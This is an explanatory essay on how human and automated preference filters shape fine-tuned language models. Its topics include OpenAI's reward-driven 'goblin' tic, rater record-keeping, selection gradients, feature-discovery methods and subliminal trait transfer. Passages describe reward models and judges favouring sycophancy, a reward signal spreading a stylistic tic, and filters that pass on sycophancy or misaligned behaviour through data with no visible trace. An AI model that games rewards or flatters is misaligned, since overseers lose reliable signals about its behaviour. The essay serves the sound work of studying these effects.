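A tic can also spread through reused outputs. Developers often fine-tune a model on text that an earlier one wrote during reinforcement learning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a loop in which a playful style earns a higher reward, the tic becomes more common in the model's outputs, and fine-tuning on those outputs makes the next model more likely to produce it.

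The evidence is less clear on how far the habit spread among ordinary users. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post, reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, use of "goblin" rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality but fell by 3.2% under the default one. If these figures are right, nearly all the growth users saw in that period came from Nerdy itself. GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence of spread, because it never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

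OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. It made both changes together, so a drop in goblin mentions in later models would not show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the reused text.

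## What do the records of accepted and rejected answers reveal about the filter?

OpenAI could trace the goblins in its models' outputs to one reward signal because it still had outputs with and without the creatures, along with their scores. A developer that uses human raters can run a similar analysis if it has kept the rejected answers. These records show which traits raters accepted more often and help separate the effects of traits that tend to occur together. They cannot prove that a trait caused a choice, and they provide no evidence about the effect of a trait that every candidate answer shared.

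### Why the accepted answers are not enough

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues write the probability of a record in a preference dataset as a product of three factors:

$$\Pr(p)\;\cdot\;\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\;\cdot\;\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Someone writes a prompt $p$, a generator produces two candidate answers $r_A$ and $r_B$, and a rater makes a choice $y$ between them. The accepted answers depend on all three steps, but only the rater's choice describes the filter.

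The accepted answers alone don't show how raters treated confidence, because different filters can produce the same accepted set. In the earlier example, raters accepted confident answers more often than hedged ones, which raised the confident share from 30% to 38%. Raters who ignored tone would have produced the same accepted set if 38% of the candidates had been confident. Raters who disliked confidence, accepting 25% of confident answers and 50% of hedged ones, would also have produced it if 55% of the candidates had been confident.

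The finished model is even harder to interpret, as users of text-davinci-002 found. Fine-tuning may copy the accepted answers imperfectly, and developers usually mix in other data.

### What to keep

| Record | What a developer cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Every candidate, including rejects, with its prompt and the generator's version and settings | Compare the accepted answers with what the raters had to choose from |
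| Which candidates the rater saw together | Separate raters' preferences from differences between easy and hard prompts |
| A code for each rater | Tell a divided group from an indifferent one |
| Display order | Separate a liking for an answer from a liking for its position |
| Time spent | Tell quick judgements from careful ones |
| Instructions and screen layout | Separate raters' own tastes from what the developer asked for |

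The code for each rater is useful because an average can hide disagreement. Movva and colleagues used the codes in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, to estimate how much each annotator's taste differed from the group's. The group strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Without the codes, those annotators' choices would have looked like noise. The preference for lists also varied with age, gender and education.

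Developers need to record the order in which answers are displayed when the rater chooses between them. Movva and colleagues randomly swapped the labels A and B before their analysis, so that a statistical model could not learn that A usually wins. But swapping labels afterwards cannot correct a dataset in which longer answers mostly appeared on the left. If voters favour the left side, as Arena found in some of its comparisons, the analysis would attribute to length an advantage that came from position.

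The time raters take on each judgement matters because the evidence on confident answers suggests that they rely on tone most when they hurry. If raters prefer a confident tone much more strongly in their fastest judgements, the developer has reason to suspect that they are not checking the facts. This would be weak evidence by itself, since people may also decide quickly when an answer is obviously good.

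### Differentials and gradients

Even complete records often leave the reason for a choice unclear, because two answers usually differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first in the alphabet. The standard statistical model behind reward models treats both differences as equally plausible reasons.

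One remedy is to show people what a model would infer about their preferences from each choice and let them correct it. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, and the corrections helped to predict further choices. Neither experiment used chatbot answers, and raters may find it harder to say what they liked about those.

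Another remedy is a statistical method that biologists have used for decades. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) showed how to measure selection on several related traits at once. The method separates the selection differential, the total change in a trait's average, from the selection gradient, the effect of that trait when the other measured traits stay constant.

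Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, sets out the mathematics. Let $z$ be the list of a candidate's traits. Let $w$ be its relative fitness, which for a filter is 1 for an accepted candidate and 0 for a rejected one, divided by the overall acceptance rate. Let $P$ be the table of the traits' variances and covariances. Then the differentials $s$ and the gradients $\beta$ are

$$s = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z), \qquad \beta = P^{-1}s, \qquad s_i=\sum_j \beta_j P_{ij}$$

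In the last equation, a trait's differential is its own gradient times its variance, plus each other trait's gradient times the covariance between the two traits.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 explanations. Half have headings, half include a worked example, and most explanations with one also have the other. Raters care only about the worked example.

| Candidates | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
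| Headings and a worked example | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| A worked example only | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Headings only | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Neither | 400 | 80 (20%) |

Headings appear in 50% of the candidates and 65% of the accepted answers, a differential of 15 percentage points. But headings make no difference to acceptance either among answers with a worked example or among those without one, so the gradient for headings is zero. Having a worked example raises relative fitness from 0.5 to 1.5, so the gradient for worked examples is 1. The covariance between the two traits is 0.15, so worked examples account for the whole differential for headings (1 × 0.15 = 0.15).

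The differential predicts how much more a model trained on this accepted set will use headings, whatever the reason accepted answers have more of them. The gradient is a better guide to what would happen if the developer told the generator to add headings to every answer. In this example, raters would accept no more answers than before.

Lande and Arnold's data contain a similar case. After a storm, Arnold collected 94 shield bugs, 39 of them alive, from the shore of Lake Michigan. The survivors had a smaller scutellum, the plate on the back, by 0.28 standard deviations. But its gradient was −0.17 with a standard error of 0.15, so the evidence for a direct effect is weak. Average thorax size hardly changed (−0.06), although its gradient was strongly positive (0.58). A large thorax seemed to help a bug survive and large wings seemed to harm it, but bugs with a large thorax also tended to have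 large wings, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Similarly, raters may care about a trait even if its average barely changes.

Both measures are easy to calculate. *Reproductive success of captively bred and naturally spawned Chinook salmon* obtained the differentials for body size and arrival date from two separate regressions, and the gradients from one regression that included both traits. It compared each fish with others of the same sex in the same season. Similarly, an analysis of a filter can compare each candidate answer with others for the same prompt, so that easy prompts do not distort the result.

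A regression can hold constant only the traits that someone has measured. If nobody had recorded the worked examples, headings would have had a gradient of 0.6 instead of zero. In *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, a review of 40 years of this research, Svensson (2023) discusses critics who advise treating any gradient as a hypothesis that needs an experiment. Adding more traits can also mislead. Suppose that headings make answers easier to follow, and raters accept more answers with headings for that reason. If the developer adds a score for ease of reading to the regression, the gradient for headings may fall to zero, even though headings led raters to accept more answers.

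Chance differences in small samples can also make selection look stronger than it is. Svensson reports that the typical gradient in published studies of wild populations was 0.16 in standardised units, but could be as low as 0.05 after correcting for sampling error.

### Finding traits that nobody listed

Lande and Arnold's method needs a list of traits, and the developer may not think of the right ones. Movva and colleagues build the list from the data. They applied their method to seven English-language preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding.

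They first turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's captures how the two differ, but a person can't read the result. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs these differences from 32 features, with only about four active for a typical pair. Using so few features at once tends to make each one correspond to a single recognisable difference. A feature's value is positive when the first answer has more of it and negative when the second does.

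Next, a language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different examples. To test each description, a second model reads 300 other pairs and decides which answer fits the description better. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these choices and the feature's values. The researchers keep the best description of each feature, and drop the feature if the correlation could be due to chance. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass.

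The descriptions are only approximate, with an average fidelity of 0.33. Movva and colleagues recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values before drawing conclusions from a description. The number of traits found also depends partly on the number of features chosen. In Community Alignment, the method found 24 distinct traits with 32 features and 72 with 128.

The last step is a regression for each feature that passed:

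$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the rater chose the first answer, $z_j$ is the value of the feature and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ describes the feature's association with winning when the answers are equally long. It resembles a selection gradient but holds only length constant, so it can partly reflect other features that tend to occur with this one. As a check, the researchers put the ten strongest features of each of five datasets into a joint regression, and 47 of the 50 still predicted the raters' choices.

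### What the candidates allow raters to express

The first two steps don't use the raters' choices. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the candidate answers differ and on which raters could therefore show a preference. The regression then identifies the expressed preferences, the features that predict which answers raters chose.

Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question at all. Community Alignment's came from a single model instructed to write four answers expressing diverse values, so they differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice or the environment. Someone who looked only at the choices could conclude that the two groups of annotators cared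 about different things, when they had been offered different kinds of answers.

Community Alignment shows how the model that generates the answers can shape annotators' apparent preferences. At equal length, annotators strongly disfavoured answers that emphasised sustainability, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Judging by the examples, they probably disliked the irrelevance of these answers rather than concern for the environment. Asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the model recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. Asked for help with building a website, it began with the environmental impact of web hosting. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

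### How much of the raters' behaviour the features explain

Movva and colleagues compared how well their readable features and a reward model fine-tuned on the same choices predicted which answer raters chose. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the prediction for the first answer is higher in a pair where the rater chose that answer than in a pair where the rater chose the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

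The share was 93% on LMArena, a dataset of votes from Chatbot Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness. The LMArena list therefore probably covers most of what a reward model would learn from those votes. On HH-RLHF, most of the pattern in the raters' choices remains unexplained, so a trait's absence from the list is poor evidence that raters ignored it.

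Some of the missing information is probably about how well an answer fits its prompt, since the method uses only the answers. Embeddings also capture little about whether an answer is correct, which is one reason the researchers left out factual and technical questions. The method therefore cannot show whether people accept confident answers for their tone or their accuracy.

The researchers separately checked the features against 5,000 choices from Community Alignment for which annotators had written down their reasons. A language model matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features seem to reflect things that people noticed, though people's accounts of their own reasons are not always reliable.

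### What raters favoured in seven datasets

The table lists some of the larger effects. The change in win rate is an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus its predicted chance when the rival has more, for answers of equal length. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the feature was active.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs |
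|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer of several sentences | +44 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
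| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | Gives a short, minimal response | −34 | 42% |

A change of −31 points means that the refusing answer wins about 34.5% of the time and the other answer 65.5%. The effect on an accepted set also depends on how often the candidates differ. If a developer kept only LMArena's winners, the share of refusing answers would fall from 50% to about 34.5% in the 16% of pairs where the feature was active, or by roughly 2.5 percentage points overall. Formatting has a weaker effect in each pair but varies in many more pairs. The same rough calculation, leaving length aside, gives a rise of about 4.3 points in the share of heavily formatted answers.

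The preference against refusals is not simply annoyance at needless caution. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs with the highest values of this feature and found that the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning answers often contained unsafe content. Voters also disfavoured answers that avoided sexual content, even in pairs where neither answer refused. (Reversing some of the choices against refusals produced a safer reward model.)

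The 19-point advantage for formatting seems to conflict with LMSYS's style analysis, which found that lists, headings and bold type had little effect once length was held constant. But LMSYS also controlled for the overall strength of the models that wrote the answers, and Movva and colleagues did not. If stronger models format their answers more heavily, some of the 19-point advantage is due to the quality of the models rather than the formatting.

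Raters for HH-RLHF penalized uncertainty, perhaps because they reasonably wanted a helpful answer where one was possible. A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether.

A language model labelled 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same features, so that preferences could be compared directly. Preferences on Reddit and LMArena were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a clear advantage on LMArena, while the largest effect on PRISM was a dislike of informality. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance, but Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured them.

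Developers often pool several preference datasets, so opposite tastes could cancel out or combine in unintended ways. The datasets also differ in their prompts and candidate answers, so the contrasts do not show that the people themselves differ. For example, a joke that suits a Reddit thread may be out of place in a conversation about abortion.

### Written principles and executable tests

Two other methods search the same kind of records for patterns but express them differently. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of written principles. The name refers to constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers by following such a list, called a constitution. The inverse problem is to start with the judgements and find the list $c$, of at most $n$ principles, that best reproduces them:

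$$\arg\max_{c}\;\text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad |c|\le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices of a language model $M$ that follows the list.

A language model first generates principles that could explain the rater's choice in individual pairs of answers, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar principles and keep one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to many pairs, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. The final list contains the principles with the largest surplus of correct votes over incorrect ones.

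A language model can often guess ordinary human preferences without any list, so they are a poor test of this method. Findeis and colleagues also tested it on reversed choices from AlpacaEval, a dataset of human judgements. On pairs not used to make the list, GPT-4o matched the reversed choices 27% of the time without a list and 66% with one. In a larger repeat, the figures were 34% and 61%. The lists therefore contain information about the choices, but leave many unexplained.

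Findeis and colleagues also tested how well suspicious principles predicted about 13,000 human choices. Preferring the overly long answer matched the human choice in 57% of the Chatbot Arena cases to which it applied and 58% of those in PRISM. Preferring the answer with a numbered list matched 62% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 72% in PRISM. Preferring the answer that was neutral at the expense of information matched 41% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. These scores do not control for length, which may inflate the figures for lists.

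The researchers warn that different lists of principles may fit the same data equally well, and that raters may not have followed any of them. When Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, 43 of their 50 leading features predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 of 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles also missed LMArena voters' preferences for unsafe answers and for formatting. But they did better than the features on PKU-SafeRLHF, and each method found patterns that the other missed, so a developer could reasonably use both.

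*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) expresses each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a minimum number of words or the presence of "never". After repairing faulty code and removing duplicates, *UNMASK* tests whether each pattern is associated with a label in one part of the data, and keeps it only if the association reappears in another part. The code always gives the same answer for the same text, which isn't guaranteed when a language model interprets a principle or describes a feature. However, code of this kind cannot detect topic, tone or meaning.

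Ravuru and Srivastava developed the method for text classifiers but also tried it on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models. In the safety questions, the odds of one of the two labels were 161 times as high with apologetic refusals as without them. In another subset, length and formatting dominated the patterns linked to rejection. In a subset about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed, which could mean that there was no surface pattern or that the code could not express it.

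These results provide little evidence about human filters. Ravuru and Srivastava call the test set a human preference benchmark, but its developers built the chosen and rejected answers with a separate procedure for each subset. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that the safety labels are synthetic, with manual checks. In one pair found by that audit, the chosen answer declined to write a *Game of Thrones* script on copyright grounds, while the rejected answer attempted it. The pattern of refusals may therefore reflect how the developers built the set rather than what people prefer.

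A strong association in the data also doesn't necessarily affect a model trained on it. Ravuru and Srivastava's main experiments were on judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, had no detectable influence on either of the two models tested. They did not run this check on the reward-model data.

### Traits that the generator never varied

All of these methods learn from differences between candidates. If every candidate opens by praising the question, the records contain no choice between answers with and without praise. The differential for praise is therefore zero, and there is no gradient, whether raters love the praise or merely tolerate it. Fine-tuning will still copy the praise. More raters would not help, because they would be judging the same answers.

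The first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method need only the candidate answers, so a developer can use them to find some of these gaps before paying for ratings. If the list of measurable preferences contains nothing about hedging, for example, the developer can change the prompts, add a second generator or ask the first for more varied answers. The choice affects the kind of variety that results. The answers in PRISM came from many models and varied more in style, while those in Community Alignment came from one model asked for diverse values and varied more in content.

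Traits that almost always occur together cause a similar difficulty. In the example with headings and worked examples, 200 of the 1,000 candidates had one trait without the other, and the estimate depended on them. With only 10 such candidates, a few arbitrary decisions by raters could reverse the result. With none, the table $P$ has no inverse and no analysis can separate the two traits, so the developer would have to produce answers that have only one of them.

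## How can experiments show what the filter responds to?

In an experiment, a developer can separate traits that always occur together in the records by writing answers that have one trait without the other and choosing which raters see them. Changing one trait at a time shows whether raters respond to it, and hiding test items among ordinary answers shows how carefully they read. To learn how the filter affects a model, a developer can train one copy on accepted answers and another on a random selection of the same candidates. Researchers have used the first two methods with people, but there seems to be no published example of the third with a human filter.

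### Pairs that differ in one trait

A counterfactual pair is two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one trait. If raters accept the confident version more often than a hedged version with the same content, they are responding to the tone.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs for five traits: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the trait, then rewrote the result to remove it. Three people compared the two rewrites, and the majority decided. Most were crowd workers, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were technical. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

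People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 47.5%. Both chose the structured version in about 89.5% of pairs. On sycophancy, people split roughly evenly, while three commercial models used as judges chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time.

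GPT-4o had instructions to make these answers longer and change nothing else, so the extra words were mostly padding. This may explain why the result for length seems to contradict the evidence that people usually choose the longer of two answers. People may like the information that longer answers usually contain but dislike padding, as Hu and colleagues' account of length would predict. A developer who saw only the ordinary data might wrongly conclude that padding would please raters.

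Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the reward models' preferences in 2,500 examples from the models' training data. When only one of two answers was structured, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model could have learned both preferences from these imbalances. But imbalances in the training data cannot be the whole explanation, because the reward models favoured length and vagueness much more than the people in the experiment did, even though both traits had similar correlations with the preferred answer in the training data and among those people.

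There are two reasons to be cautious about this experiment. Showing both versions side by side draws attention to the one thing that differs, so people may react to it more strongly than they would in a single answer in a queue. The paper's appendix also prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing agreement. Unless this is a printing mistake, the structure pairs did not isolate the effect of structure.

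### Rewriting twice

A model asked to change one trait of a text usually changes others too. It may correct spelling, tidy the layout or drop a qualification. If raters prefer the rewrite to the original, they may be responding to these other changes.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by never comparing a rewrite with an original. They have a model rewrite the answer to reverse the trait, then rewrite the result to restore it, and compare the two rewrites. For an answer $y$ that has the trait, the estimated effect on the reward $R$ is

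$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is the rewrite without the trait and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ puts it back. Both versions have now been through the rewriting model, so its habits should affect both equally and cancel out in the average.

To test the method, the researchers chose a trait that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One such review, with errors in 30% of its words, earned a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the spelling without being asked, which raised the reward to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated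 effect of zero. As the researchers added more errors, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The method is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. When Reber and colleagues applied it to leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than in a simple comparison of long and short answers.

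They prove that the estimate is right on average under two conditions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of the trait. Length may break the first condition, since a model asked to expand an answer might add examples, and one asked to shorten it might cut caveats. Human filters may break the second. If a confident tone helps an answer only because it hides errors, and the rewriting model corrects those errors, both rewrites will be correct and the effect of tone will disappear, so experimenters have to check that the rewrites keep the original errors.

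The researchers tested reward models, but the same pairs of rewrites would work with human raters. A developer would randomly assign the two rewrites in each pair to different raters in an accept-or-reject queue and compare the acceptance rates. This would measure how raters respond to rewritten text, which may read differently from the generator's own text.

### Test items in a live queue

A developer can test raters during their normal work by planting errors. The developer takes an answer known to be correct, changes a date or a line of code, and puts it in the queue. The share of planted errors that raters accept estimates the share of real errors they miss. With 100 planted errors, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points. Writing each error into both a confident and a hedged answer would also test directly whether tone makes errors harder to notice. Invented errors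 may be easier to spot than a model's own, so mistakes that an expert has already found in the generator's answers make better test items. The developer must remove all test items before training.

Showing a rater the same answer twice measures consistency, provided the repeats are far enough apart that the rater does not remember the first judgement. If a rater has a settled opinion of each answer but departs from it by accident with probability $e$, two judgements of the same answer agree with probability $1-2e(1-e)$, so 82% agreement implies that $e$ is 10%. These accidents shrink the gap between two acceptance rates by the factor $1-2e$, so settled opinions that differ by 15 points produce a gap of only 12 points in the data. The 12-point gap is the right one for predicting what enters the training set, although the 15-point gap is a better guide to the raters' tastes.

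Randomising the order of answers keeps the effect of a trait from being confused with the effect of position. When raters compare two answers side by side, each answer should appear on the left in half of the comparisons. When raters judge answers one at a time, order also matters, because a mediocre answer may look good after three bad ones.

In their study of crowd workers, Hosking and colleagues used another kind of test item, which they call a distractor. A distractor is an answer that the same model wrote to a different prompt, so it can be fluent and accurate but does not address the request. Workers rated distractors below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of the workers were paying attention.

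The workers also marked errors in the distractors. They correctly reported more problems with relevance, and no more repetition or formatting errors than usual. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the prompt and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers first decided an answer was bad and then found faults to match.

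Distractors test little beyond whether raters notice relevance. A developer who relied on them alone would have judged these raters excellent, even though they were among the workers who missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers.

### How many judgements are enough?

The number of judgements depends mostly on the size of the difference. Suppose raters accept one version of an answer with probability $p_1$ and the other with probability $p_2$, and each judgement is independent. The number needed for each version is approximately

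$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size.

Distinguishing a 50% acceptance rate from 35% takes about 170 judgements per version, from 45% about 1,560, and from 48% about 9,800. Small preferences therefore take many judgements to detect, even though they can matter if selection is repeated over many rounds.

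Judgements are seldom fully independent. Suppose each rater sees only one version and judges 20 answers, and differences in strictness between raters account for 5% of the variation. The number of judgements needed then grows by a factor of $1+19\times0.05=1.95$, from about 170 to about 330. The developer can avoid most of this increase by giving every rater an equal mix of both versions, but never both versions of the same answer, because a strict rater then lowers both acceptance rates. The answers also need to vary, since another hundred choices on each of Juzek and Ward's 30 pairs would have revealed little about other texts.

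Testing many traits raises the risk of a false alarm. If ten traits have no effect, an experiment that tests each at the 5% level has a 40% chance of reporting an effect for at least one. Testing each at the 0.5% level lowers this risk to about 5%, but requires about 70% more judgements.

By these standards, the human results in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* are imprecise. Excluding ties and split votes left 85 to 98 pairs for each trait. The low figures for length and jargon are still clearly below 50%. The even split on sycophancy, based on 85 pairs, is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 61%, so it does not show that people are indifferent to agreement.

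### Letting some candidates bypass the filter

All these tests examine traits that someone has thought of, and none of them show how the raters' decisions affect a trained model. A developer can measure that effect by training two copies of the same starting model. Suppose the generator writes four candidate answers to each of 10,000 prompts and raters keep the one they think is best. The developer fine-tunes the first copy on the 10,000 accepted answers and the second on answers picked at random, one from each set of four. The prompts, the number of examples and the training settings are the same, so a consistent difference between the two models must come from the raters' choices.

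The developer can collect the random set without disrupting normal work by letting a small share of candidates bypass the raters until there are enough. Any separate safety check should apply to both sets. The developer should also train several models on each set, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance, and sampling more answers from one model does not show how much they differ.

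The second copy is essential because fine-tuning on any data is likely to change how a model answers an open-ended question such as "What is your favorite tree?", as the blog post *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out. A developer who compared the filtered model only with the starting model would wrongly attribute those changes to the filter.

No company seems to have published this comparison with people as the filter. The nearest design, described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), uses an automated score designed to pass on either sycophancy or misaligned behaviour. The researchers used the score to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs. They trained five different models on the selected pairs and, for comparison, trained models on a random subset. The intended trait rose in all five compared with both the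 starting model and random selection. Choosing among existing answers can therefore change a model's character, at least when the filter is designed to do so.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) involved people more directly. It started with 200 examples for teaching a model when to refuse. A computer method flagged suspicious examples, one person decided which to remove, and a second person checked the decisions. The model trained on the remaining examples distinguished harmful from harmless requests better than the starting model in both evaluations. Neither the model trained on all 200 examples nor one trained after an automatic removal did so in both. The experiment did not include a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random, so part of the benefit could have come from training on fewer examples.

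*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021) used a filter trained on 10,000 human judgements of whether GPT-3's statements about everyday situations were correct. The researchers trained smaller models on filtered and unfiltered statements and had people judge the accuracy of the models' output. They also examined what the filter removed and found awkward phrasing as well as faulty logic. Although the raters had judged only correctness, the filter had also learned something about style from them. The researchers did not measure how the smaller models' style changed.

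More recent comparisons also tend to measure only quality. *CuratorKIT* (2026) reports that automatic filtering improved a standard score for overlap with reference answers by 3.1% with a small generator and by 0.5% with a larger one. Such a test would miss a change in tone. Even research on human preferences often uses a substitute for human judges. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), for example, uses reward functions to choose the outputs in each round.

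### Traits that readers cannot see

Comparing the accepted and random answers without training a model on them can miss what the filter selects for, as subliminal learning shows. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from data in which a reader sees no trace of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard anything that is not a number. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the lists, without the system prompt. When they ask for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

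In that experiment the trait comes from the model that writes the data. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) put the trait in the filter instead. A neutral model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, the judge, calculated how much more probable each sequence became when the judge's system prompt expressed love for a particular animal. The researchers kept the sequence with the largest increase for each prompt. After fine-tuning on the kept sequences, the neutral model gave the judge's animal a higher probability than a control model did on 66% of questions for cats, 98% for lions and 72% for pandas.

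The control had trained on the sequences that were most predictable to an unbiased judge, rather than on a random selection. The effect also depended on access to the judge's internal probabilities. When the same judge instead named the sequence it preferred, models trained on its choices still beat the control on 54% to 82% of questions, depending on the animal. But models trained to prefer the sequences it had rejected did even better, at 66% to 100%, so the judge's bias toward the animal cannot explain the shift. A human rater's click is more like naming a preferred sequence than like providing internal probabilities.

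Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain how selection can have such an effect. They score an answer $r$ to a prompt $p$ by how much a system prompt $s$ describing the trait would raise its probability:

$$\Delta = \log \Pr[r\mid s,p] - \log \Pr[r\mid p]$$

Most answers have nothing to do with the trait, but their scores are rarely exactly zero. The small effects add up when many answers with slightly positive scores are selected. Suppose each example pushes the model towards the trait by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Nobody could detect the push in one example. Over 10,000 examples, the pushes add up to 200, while the random variation adds up to only about 100. In one experiment, a model trained on preference data selected this way replied in Spanish, although the original dataset contained no Spanish.

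We don't know whether human choices leave such a pattern. *Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs* describes a small test of models trained on choices that raters from four countries made in neutral conversations. The models did not reliably adopt those countries' opinions on other subjects. This result deserves little weight because the test used only about 600 pairs per country and a very small model, and because the forum where the post appeared automatically rejected it under a rule against AI-written text.

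Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurred only when the teacher and student shared a base model. They also showed mathematically why this matters. If two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs moves it toward the other under suitable conditions. Developers who fine-tune a model on its own accepted answers usually meet the shared-base requirement.

Researchers have since disagreed about how strict the condition is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required. But two months later, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reported transfer, though much weaker, between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher developed a stronger preference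 than every control, and the typical gain among these was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% beat every control, and the typical gain was 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often needed long training that also damaged the models' general language ability.

Transfer is also uneven. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a preference for whales passed through ordinary news summaries almost every time, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the effect to the 5% to 18% of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. Paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from different teachers mostly suppressed transfer.

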